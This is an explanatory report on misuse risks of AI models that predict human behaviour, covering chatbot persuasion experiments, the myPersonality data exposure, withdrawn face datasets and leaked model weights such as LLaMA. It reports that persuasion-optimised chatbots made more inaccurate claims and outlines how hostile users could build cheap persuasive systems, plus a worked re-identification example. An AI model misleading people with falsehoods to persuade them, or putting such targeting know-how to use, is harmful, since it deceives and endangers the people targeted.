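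Even a model with a correlation of 0.32 would save a lot of money. Surveys of real people are also imprecise, especially when the sample is small. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly divided, a survey needs about 280 respondents per message to get a typical error of 3 percentage points, the same as the model in the example. Testing 100 messages that way would take 28,000 people.

Large errors in simulated polls don't rule out using them to compare messages. Pew Research Center's digital twins were off by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. But if a simulation overstates support for a tax by 15 points whichever leaflet is tested, its estimate of the difference between two leaflets can still be right. Errors that vary by subject are more of a problem. Pew's twins somewhat overstated worry about healthcare costs and greatly understated worry about electricity prices, so a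 campaign using them to choose between those two themes could easily have picked the wrong one.

### Letting a predictor choose the words

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind of selection on real people. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. For part of the project, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and the predictor chose which one to send.

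The table compares this with other ways of making the chatbots more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A predictor choosing replies, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
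| A predictor choosing replies, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier successful conversations | 0.26, too small to distinguish from zero |

The predictor raised the effect of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of the far larger GPT-4o. Hackenburg says in a University of Oxford news release (2025) that very small models can be "fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones. In the trial, the improvement came from having a second model predict people's reactions, while fine-tuning the persuader on conversations that had worked brought no clear benefit.

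The gain was much smaller for the leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too alike for selection to help much (a small s in the formula). All the candidate replies at each turn also came from the same prompt. The researchers expect selection to work better with replies from several prompts, so a determined user might get better results than they did.

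They warn that people with limited computing power could make persuasive systems this way. The data would be harder to get. The predictor was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on tens of thousands of conversations, with a record of how each person's opinion changed. A hostile group would have to recruit thousands of people to build something similar, or get the data or a trained predictor from someone who had already done so.

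Selection with the predictor also reduced the share of accurate claims by the open-weight models by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis identified as likely to be the most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But a hostile user could skip the work of correcting such errors, which an honest organisation would have to do.

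### Tailoring a message to one person

A more familiar fear is that someone will infer people's personalities from their posts, then send them the messages that work best on people like them. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues as evidence that psychological tailoring can influence what people do online. Matz's team showed Facebook users ads that did or did not match their personality, and counted clicks and purchases. Dean Eckles and other critics objected that Facebook's software decided which users saw each ad. The groups may therefore have differed from the start, which makes the study weak support for claims that Cambridge Analytica's targeting worked.

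Research with chatbots has not settled whether personalisation makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) treats personalisation as decisive, largely because of an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. In that experiment, GPT-4 with personal information about the participants had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human without the information, which would raise an even chance to 64.4%. But GPT-4 differed from the human persuaders in more than what it knew, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the personal information.

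Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation by giving the model information about the participant in some conversations but not in others. The information included the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender, education, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any method. This is good evidence against large gains from ordinary demographic and political data, but weaker evidence about detailed personality profiles, which they did not test. A conversation may also make a profile less useful, since people reveal what matters to them as they talk.

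Models also have trouble predicting how a particular person will react to a particular post. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports on a study from September 2026 in which 27 models predicted the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to 56 simulated posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time, but always guessing the most common reaction would have been right 79.3% of the time. In a simpler test with only likes and dislikes, the best models scored about 65.5% on a measure that weights both equally, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models fuller profiles of the participants hardly helped. Individual targeting would therefore often choose the wrong message, although this may matter little to a sender who can contact millions of people cheaply.

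### Opinions and actions

Many hostile users want people to do something, such as send money, join a riot or stay at home on election day. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

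The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second study. With so few comparisons, both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5. Still, supplying facts about the issue, the strategy that had changed opinions most in earlier research, produced the fewest signatures of the eight.

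This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model trained mainly on questionnaires. Suppose the model's predictions correlate 0.4 with a message's effect on opinions, and that effect correlates 0.18 with the message's effect on actions. If the predictions have no other connection with the effect on actions, they correlate with it at 0.4 × 0.18, or about 0.07. Choosing the message predicted to work best out of 100 would then gain less than 0.2 points, with s again at 1 point.

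The choice of strategy also mattered less than getting people to talk. All eight strategies worked, with gains between 16.2 and 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants were paid, think the main difficulty outside a study would be getting people's attention. University of Zurich researchers tried AI persuasion on an online forum without telling its users.

A behaviour model might be more useful for deciding whom to contact. In the petition studies, the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An organiser who could identify silent sympathisers from their posts could concentrate on them. A fraudster could similarly target people who seem lonely or trusting.

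### What a specialised model adds to a chatbot

General-purpose chatbots are already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, a chatbot raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers. The advantage seems to come mostly from how fast chatbots can produce information. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A psychological model of the listener would not increase this speed advantage.

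The effects in elections may be smaller. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment in which researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue for immigration or against the minimum wage. The models complied in 100% of conversations, so the companies' safeguards did not prevent ordinary political persuasion. A political manipulator can therefore often get the writing done without a leaked research model. The result doesn't show that the same models would help with fraud or threats, because arguing about a minimum wage is legitimate.

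A specialised model could still make better predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained the Socrates models on individual answers from 400,491 participants in past experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). The training brought the strongest model's predictions 36% closer to the real distribution of answers in studies it had not been trained on. In tests by Ye and colleagues, Chiron's predicted effect sizes correlated 0.873 with the real ones, compared with 0.540 to 0.703 for the other models.

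If those correlations held among similar messages, choosing the best of 100 would gain 2.2 points with Chiron and 1.4 to 1.8 with the others, again assuming s is 1 point. The real advantage is probably smaller. The correlations come from only 25 effects in eight studies, so chance could explain much of the difference. They also compare effects from different experiments, which makes all of them higher than they would be for a propagandist's drafts. And Chiron learned to simulate groups using psychology and management studies, with scenarios such as workplace negotiations, not tests of propaganda.

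Chiron, the specialised model, is only slightly better than the general-purpose models for choosing people by their traits. If somebody used it to pick out the 10% of a large group whose writing seemed most anxious, those people would be about 0.7 standard deviations more anxious than average, assuming Chiron predicts anxiety as accurately as it predicts traits on average. With the general-purpose models, the figure would be about 0.6.

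When someone runs a downloaded model, there is also no company that can refuse a request or notice a pattern of abuse. Besides the 127 requests to measure people's traits, GPT-6 Sol refused 60 requests to predict their answers in Ye and colleagues' tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 98 requests to simulate participants in experiments. These counts do not establish whether the models were trained to avoid psychological profiling or reacted to something else, such as a mention of mental illness or the wording of a task. Refusals were rare, affecting 1.3% of the 4,767 test cases for prediction and about 2.3% of the planned participants for simulation, if each participant needed one request. At those rates, a hostile user would gain more from the privacy of a downloaded model than from avoiding refusals.

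### When the user is a government

Some hostile uses of prediction involve no persuasion. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) gives the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which could help the emergency services plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause as much harm as possible. In its other example, a government simulates how immigrants respond to policy. One government might use the results to improve housing and healthcare, while another might look for the enforcement operations that drive out the most people. The model could be identical in both cases. The difference is how much power the institution using it has over the people being simulated.

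Luo and colleagues also point out that such simulations are very hard to validate, because a government that adopts one policy never sees what would have happened under the others. Records of a marginalised group's past behaviour don't solve the problem, because earlier discrimination shaped that behaviour. They therefore propose three conditions for using these simulations in policy. Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. The people simulated should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, and should be able to contest the results. Each simulation should be independently validated, with a public record of who commissioned and checked it and a way for those affected to seek redress.

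These conditions would be useful to a government that wants public trust. Luo and colleagues expect policymakers to adopt simulations slowly, and think voluntary rules can work while the community of developers and users is small. Such rules are plausible for the people who build the models, who can decide what to make and whom to give it to. They offer little protection once a security service has its own copy, since the service could run the model without telling anyone.

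Inaccurate predictions could still help a hostile user. A team planning an evacuation needs to know that its simulation is right before lives depend on it, whereas a propagandist can send out a message, see whether it works and try another. Luo and colleagues warn that a government seeking to tighten its borders could use simulated behaviour to justify harsher controls or unequal treatment, and for that purpose the forecast may only have to look scientific.

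## Research data that were exposed or withdrawn but stay in use

To build a model that infers personality from writing, researchers need posts or essays by people who have also taken a personality test. Collecting these takes years, so copying an existing set saves a lot of work. One of the largest sets came from myPersonality, a quiz on Facebook. A working login to its database was on a public website for about four years.

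### The quiz and the password

David Stillwell created the myPersonality quiz in 2007, just before he started a doctorate, and meant to share it with his 50 Facebook friends. It spread to friends of friends, and by 2012, when he and Michal Kosinski closed it, six million people had taken one of its questionnaires. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) say on their *myPersonality Project website* that about 40% of users also chose to donate data from their Facebook profiles. To do so, users had to accept a consent statement and then confirm their choice in a second window. The app recorded nothing about their friends, unlike the app Aleksandr Kogan used to gather data for Cambridge Analytica.

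Stillwell and Kosinski removed people's names and let other researchers apply for the data through a website. According to Naked Security's *Facebook app left 3 million users’ data exposed for four years*, which summarises a New Scientist investigation, more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions registered, including employees of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook. Registrants had to agree to conditions, such as not trying to identify the participants.

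One of them, a university lecturer, gave the login to students for a course project. The login ended up in a file on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could easily find it through a web search. Stillwell and Kosinski say the lecturer put the file there for the class, while Help Net Security's *Careless researchers expose millions of Facebook users’ sensitive data* says the students published it by accident. Strangers could then download the database without applying or accepting any conditions.

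Stillwell and Kosinski learned of the file in April 2018 and closed the lecturer's account. They also stopped sharing the data with other researchers that month, though they say they stopped because vetting projects and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people.

### How many people were in the database

News reports gave very different numbers of people affected, mostly because they counted different things. ITPro's *4 million Facebook users' details 'exposed by Cambridge academics'* has the most detailed breakdown. Fleishman's *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues* (2018) compares several of the other figures.

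| Number of people | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 6 million | Everyone who took a questionnaire |
| 2.4 million | The 40% who, by the project's own estimate, agreed to share their profiles |
| 4.3 million | People whose age, gender, location or similar details were in the database |
| 3.1 million | People whose personality scores were in the database |
| 150,000 | People whose status updates were in the database, 22 million updates in all |
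| About 4 million | Facebook's estimate of how many people installed the app |

Some of these figures are still hard to reconcile. The database held details of many more people than the 2.4 million who supposedly agreed to share their profiles. Fleishman thinks the 2.4 million figure was several years old, and some details may also have come from the quiz itself. Facebook's estimate of installations is lower than the number of people who took a questionnaire, and a spokesperson described the estimate only as the best the company could do.

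The exposed data included some personal details of 4.3 million people. For 150,000 of them, it also included their posts, about 147 each on average. It is not known how many strangers used the login.

### What the researchers, Facebook and Cambridge said

Facebook suspended the app in April 2018 and banned it in August. Archibong (2018) announced the ban for Facebook in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, saying that the project had refused an audit and had shared people's information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place".

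Stillwell replied that users had given every necessary consent. He told Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, that he was willing to give Facebook any information its terms entitled it to, but he would not tell Fleishman whether he had declined an audit. In a statement quoted in KQED's *Developer of myPersonality App Fires Back Against Facebook's Allegations*, he said that Facebook had known about the research for years, having certified the app in 2009, paid for him to attend a workshop in 2011 and invited Kosinski to present their research in 2015. This is a good answer to any suggestion that the project deceived Facebook, but it doesn't excuse the weak security. Stillwell and Kosinski say that the GitHub file was the only such incident in nine years of sharing data.

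The University of Cambridge said that it neither owned nor controlled the app or its data. Stillwell had started the project privately, five years before he joined the university, and kept the data on private servers, so the app had never gone through the university's ethics review. However, the Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, where Stillwell became deputy director, advertised the data on its website as one of the largest social science databases in history.

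The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited the centre and made 42 recommendations. ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) found that the university had deliberately left research data off its register of information, and that it was hard to establish who had had access to personal data in the centre's projects. A university in that position would struggle to recall a data set because it would not know whom to contact. ICO decided that Cambridge was not legally responsible for the data under investigation and considered no enforcement action against it. In November 2018 ICO was still assessing how easily somebody could identify the people in the myPersonality database.

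### How to identify someone without a name

The database gave each person a number instead of a name. The number linked their age, gender and location to their test results and, for some people, their posts. These details can identify a person together even if none of them would alone.

Suppose a record belongs to a 34-year-old woman in a town of 100,000 people. About half the residents are female, and perhaps one in 80 is 34, which leaves 625 women. In one post she mentions passing her driving test that month, and in another she complains about choir practice. If one in 100 of these women passed a test that month and one in 20 sings in a choir, and the two are unrelated, the number of women who would match by chance is about

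100,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/100 × 1/20 ≈ 0.3

A woman on Facebook who fits all these details is therefore probably the right one. A third post with another one-in-20 detail would reduce the expected number of chance matches to less than 0.02. If her posts are public, the search may be easier, because pasting one of her sentences into a search engine could lead to her profile. The searcher then learns her neuroticism score, which she never posted. A colleague or former partner could also start with what they know about her and look for her record.

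Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, told New Scientist that a status update, a gender and a date would be enough to identify someone. VICE News' *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook users was available online* quotes Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London as saying that any data set with enough attributes is extremely hard to anonymise. It also reports that an automated search could quickly identify millions of people. That number seems too high if the search relied on posts, because the database held posts from only 150,000 people. In the example, age, gender and town alone leave 625 candidates, although other profile details could narrow the search. Neither Dixon nor de Montjoye reported an actual case of someone being identified.

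### The records in Chiron

Ye and colleagues published Chiron in November 2026, more than eight years after Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing their myPersonality data. Chiron's 56 myPersonality training records each contain social-media writing and scores for five personality traits. The records could have come from the restricted database, but there is a more ordinary explanation.

In 2013, Stillwell and Kosinski helped organise a workshop at which research teams compared methods of inferring personality from text. Celli, Pianesi and colleagues prepared a sample of myPersonality data for it, with personality scores for 250 users and about 9,900 of their status updates (*Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition*, 2013). Celli told a mailing list for language researchers that they could download the data from the workshop's website (*DATA AVAILABLE*, 2013). The organisers planned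 to keep the sample available for later research.

Chiron's records probably came from this sample. It was public and contained the right combination of posts and scores, and a team with access to 150,000 people's posts would be unlikely to use only 56 records. But Ye and colleagues would have had to leave out most of the sample's 250 users, and they cite a 2013 paper by Kosinski and others about Facebook Likes as the source of the records, which doesn't show which file they used. There is no evidence that they used the exposed login.

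The workshop sample also has privacy problems. The organisers replaced ordinary people's names by hand but left in place names and the names of famous people. They also included measures of each user's friend network, such as its size. A post about a concert in a named town, together with an exact number of friends, could identify someone. The participants agreed to let their data be used in research, and Chiron is a research project. But they were told that the data would be anonymous, and they could hardly have expected their posts to help train a model that anyone can download.

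These records have probably had little effect on Chiron, since they make up only about 0.1% of its training records for measuring traits. Ye and colleagues also used them only to teach the model to produce scores, so it was less likely to memorise the posts than a model trained to predict the text. If the training data that Ye and colleagues put online also include these records, the data would expose the 56 people more directly than the model does.

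### Face data after withdrawal

The best evidence on what happens to data after withdrawal comes from two image collections. MS-Celeb-1M was a set of photographs that Microsoft gathered from the internet to train face recognition. It included many people who were not celebrities, such as journalists, activists and academics. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's AI-powering database of celebrity faces has been taken down*, the dataset's users included military researchers and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii. DukeMTMC was video recorded in 2014 by eight cameras on Duke University's campus for research on tracking people from one camera to another. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) notes that the people in the video had not consented to its use.

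The creators withdrew both collections in 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace. Microsoft said it withdrew its collection because its research challenge was over. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the rules of the university's ethics board.

Kenny Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, searched for remaining copies of the two collections, then read about a fifth of the papers that cited either collection or something made from it. (A different Peng led the digital-twin study in an earlier section.)

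| What they found | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | Still available on two public websites | No copies found |
| Derived data sets that still offered original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub projects that still offered models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the other papers were similar, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 370 times in papers published in 2020. The true numbers may be higher, because Kenny Peng and his co-authors did not find every derived data set. Papers take time to publish, so some researchers had probably finished working with the images before the withdrawal. The figures show that the data stayed in use, but they don't measure how many people knowingly ignored the withdrawal.

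Many users may not have known that the data had been withdrawn, since most of the use in 2020 was of derived data sets. One of these, a set of cropped images called DukeMTMC-ReID, was much more popular than the original DukeMTMC video. Neither the creators of DukeMTMC nor those of MS-Celeb-1M clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft left only filler text on its MS-Celeb-1M website, so new users could no longer read the licence there, which had prohibited redistribution.

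Later evidence is more scattered. Some researchers did stop using withdrawn data. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID*, a 2022 paper on recognising people across cameras, reports avoiding DukeMTMC because of the privacy concerns. But *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) mentions the withdrawal and still uses DukeMTMC to compare methods, because so many of the studies it covers had used it. *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (2024) lists MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, among the commonly used training sets. Google Dataset Search shows a copy of MS1MV2 on the data-sharing website Kaggle that was updated in December 2024.

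Exposed or withdrawn data stay in use partly because there is no equivalent of a product recall. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2021) proposed a standard procedure for withdrawing data, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gives researchers guidance in *Deprecated datasets*. But *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that creators still often withdrew data without explaining why or telling people not to use them.

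Even a clear notice may not stop people from using withdrawn material. Scientific journals have long had a formal way to retract papers, yet *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers, roughly one in three, were in peS2o, a collection of academic papers used to train AI. A retracted paper usually contains errors rather than private information, but the difficulty is similar because a notice in one place doesn't remove the copies held elsewhere.

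### What deletion and retraining can repair

When a data set is withdrawn, the models trained on it have to be recalled separately. A company can download a face-recognition model without ever handling the photographs it was trained on, and may not know where they came from. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but Kenny Peng and colleagues found that 18 of 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on it used licences that permitted commercial use. They also quote a representative of PyTorch, a popular set of tools for building AI, who said in a discussion of another restricted data set that a trained model might be different enough from its data for commercial use to be acceptable. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) take a stricter view in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, where they count it as a licence violation if a machine-learning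 system continues to use a data set after the data set is withdrawn.

Stillwell and Kosinski say that they never shared any myPersonality user's data for a commercial purpose. Help Net Security reports that Cambridge academics used the data to develop a tool for targeting advertisements by personality, and that customers paid to use it. Both statements could be true, because customers could use the tool without seeing anyone's records.

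If D is all the training data, S the records to remove and A the training procedure, the existing model is A(D), and deleting S from the data set leaves it unchanged. The reliable way to remove the influence of S is to train a replacement without it:

A(D without S)

Quicker methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, but it is harder to be sure that they have removed all of the data's influence.

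Retraining a model like Chiron would be fairly easy, because its makers could delete the 56 records and repeat only their own fine-tuning of Qwen. But the workshop sample had been public since 2013, so Qwen may also have been trained on it. Removing that influence would require retraining Qwen itself, which would cost far more.

Releasing a replacement does not remove the copies of the old model that people have already downloaded. A regulator can order a company to delete a model, but it first has to know that the company has one. Even when the recipient is known, deletion may be hard to verify. Kogan had access to myPersonality data for academic projects, and when he was asked to delete the data in 2014, the University of Cambridge received only his assurance that he had.

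Researchers also have a reason to keep some withdrawn data. Kenny Peng and his co-authors cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that to study systems that affect everyday life, researchers need access to the data behind them. If every copy of MS-Celeb-1M disappeared, it would be harder to find out why a model trained on it misidentified certain people. A restricted archive could allow such checks without leaving the photographs open to everyone, but it would need to control its logins better than myPersonality did.

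Retraining mainly protects the people whose records a model learned from, and does much less for the people the model is later used on. Retrained without its 56 myPersonality records, Chiron would almost certainly infer strangers' traits as well as before.

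## Leaked and stolen model weights

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a human-behaviour model's weights. There has been little reason to steal any, because anyone can download Chiron, Centaur or OdysSim. Stanford keeps its interview agents private, but they run on a commercial chatbot, so an intruder would want the interview transcripts instead. Advertising companies and security services may have private models, and they would have good reasons not to report a theft. The evidence on leaked and stolen weights therefore comes from other kinds of AI model, especially LLaMA, a language model that Meta meant to share only with approved researchers.

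### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes the release as part of Meta's commitment to open science, and says that smaller models help researchers who lack large computing infrastructure. The model came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and company laboratories could apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case and granted access under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The Decoder mentions Reddit comments that Meta gave people access without asking much, but these are hearsay.

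A week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that somebody asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. The file probably came from somebody with approved access, and there is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's computers.

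At Meta's request, Hugging Face removed the copies that users had uploaded. Later in March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights from another site. GitHub removed the script the next day, but neither removal affected the torrent.

People were also making the model easier to run. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single data-centre graphics card, while the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned that version into a chatbot that people prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, Meta's approval process would have failed to prevent this use even without the leak.

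A Meta spokesperson defended the process, telling CyberScoop that some people had tried to get round it but that it still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reports that the company had no plans to give up its open research practices. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the outcome was worse than either full openness or full secrecy. He told CyberScoop that the model remained fairly closed to the general public but was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

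Law-abiding researchers faced limits that others could ignore. The Stanford team that built Alpaca, a chatbot based on LLaMA, held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* concludes from such cases that openness is better all round, and argues that earlier open models had done much more good than harm. That was a reasonable reading of the record in March 2023, but the record was short and the earlier models were less capable.

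### The senators' letter

Three months later, on 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They accepted much of the case for openness, including the value of outside testing, and added that open models make it harder for a few companies to dominate AI.

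They objected to the release mainly because Meta had no control over downloaded copies. They also thought LLaMA had too few safeguards. For example, they wrote, LLaMA produced a note that ChatGPT refused to write, in which the sender pretends to be somebody's son and asks for money to get out of trouble. People had also used LLaMA to generate dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder.

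The senators said Meta "should have known" the model would spread, and that the company appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked nine questions, including how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent copying and how it was tracking misuse. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers, and whether it had trained LLaMA on Facebook users' posts.

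The senators' criticism of Meta's foresight is convincing. The company gave outsiders a file they could copy, and it was public within a week. The evidence of harm is weaker. A fraudster can write a begging note without AI, so LLaMA would mainly help by producing thousands of them cheaply, each adapted to its recipient. The senators also acknowledged that criminals were already using ChatGPT for phishing and financial fraud, despite its safeguards.

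Six weeks after the letter, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to the public and allowed many businesses to use them commercially. The leak may have influenced that decision, but Meta also had business reasons. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta kept releasing weights through Llama 4 in April 2025.

The release of Llama 2 in July 2023 makes the effects of the LLaMA leak hard to measure. Llama 2 was easier to get and generally better, so spammers no longer needed the leaked model. At most, the leak gave hostile users a head start of about four and a half months. The advantage from a leaked behaviour model might last longer, depending on how soon somebody released a better one.

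### Did the leak lead to ChatBIT?

ChatBIT is a Chinese model for answering questions about military matters, built to help analyse intelligence from public sources. Its makers worked at two civilian universities and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how they fine-tuned a Meta model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

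The sources disagree on which Meta model ChatBIT used. If it was Llama 2, ChatBIT had nothing to do with the leak, because Llama 2 was an open release. Zhang and colleagues call the model "LLaMA-13B", which is how Meta wrote the name of the first version. A Reuters investigation made ChatBIT widely known in November 2024. The version of the Reuters text in Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* and The Japan Times (2024) names Llama 2, but the version in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* gives only "Llama 13B".

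Later analyses don't settle which version of Llama was used. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) names Llama 2, while Haver's *Artificial Eyes* (2025) names "Llama 13B". Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) says the base was Llama 2, but describes a model trained on one trillion tokens (pieces of text) and cites Meta's paper of February 2023. Both details fit the first version of Llama. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens.

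The makers' own paper should count for most, so the first version seems somewhat more likely. But researchers are often careless about such names, and even the first version would not prove that the copy came from the torrent, since one of the universities could have applied to Meta for it. The leak would have made little difference in any case, because Llama 2 had been available for almost a year when the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024.

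ChatBIT is better evidence that a licence's ban on military use achieves little. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". Fortune (2024) points out that within days of the Reuters report, Meta was allowing American defence contractors to use Llama for similar work. Meta could change the rules for companies that obeyed them, but it had no practical way to stop the Chinese researchers.

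ChatBIT's usefulness is uncertain. It beat Vicuna, another model based on Llama, by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. These tests measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model can score higher by imitating the references' style without knowing more. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and its makers did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

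ChatBIT was built on Llama, which had already been trained on a trillion or more tokens, so its developers needed the 100,000 records only to specialise it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed the records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most such models, but that compares fine-tuning with initial training. Meta used just 27,540 examples for the first stage of turning Llama 2 into a chatbot, although it then used more than a million human judgements to refine it. A small data set therefore does not show that a fine-tuned model is harmless. The same applies to most models of human behaviour, which also depend on fine-tuning.

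Cheung also describes a project closer to modelling human behaviour, in which researchers at an institute of Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises. The model would plan for the simulated units and vary their behaviour as the terrain, threats and enemy movements changed. This research into training simulations doesn't show that the model could predict what real soldiers would do. Llama 2 was openly released, so better security at Meta would not have prevented the project. China's army has since had domestic alternatives, and Haver judges that it very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025.

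### NovelAI and Mistral

An intruder stole files from NovelAI, an online service for writing stories and making pictures. Its owner, Anlatan, launched an image generator specialising in anime on 3 October 2022, and the breach followed three days later. Nieman Lab reports that the company had to pause the service for emergency maintenance after a surge in traffic and a hacking incident. By then, the intruder had the files needed to offer the same pictures without a subscription.

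On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository and 23 copies of it. The repository linked to the leaked software and contained some of the company's code. Anlatan said it was the second time the same user had distributed its model and development code. The repository's name advertised a version for graphics cards with little memory, so people were still adapting the stolen model to run on cheaper computers eight weeks after the breach.

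A university with a private behaviour model would be in much the same position as Anlatan. The company had built its image generator from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so most of the technology was public before the theft. Anlatan lost its own specialised training, which its customers were paying for. It could still sell a convenient service with new features, but if a university had withheld its model to protect the public, a leak would defeat that purpose.

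In January 2024, an employee of a business with early access to a language model from the French company Mistral posted a compressed copy of it on the internet. This was two years before the theft of Mistral's source code. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, publicly confirmed the leak and said that the model was an old one, retrained from Llama 2, and that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies where a file came from. A watermark can help a company find out which customer was responsible for a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

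| Case | Who lost control, and how | What the owner could recover |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Anlatan, to an intruder | Some copies on GitHub came down. The leaked files stayed in circulation |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta, probably through somebody with approved access | Hugging Face and GitHub removed copies and links. The torrent continued |
| Mistral, 2024 | The customer lost control of its employee's copy, and Mistral lost control of the model | Mistral could identify the source, but not retrieve the copies |

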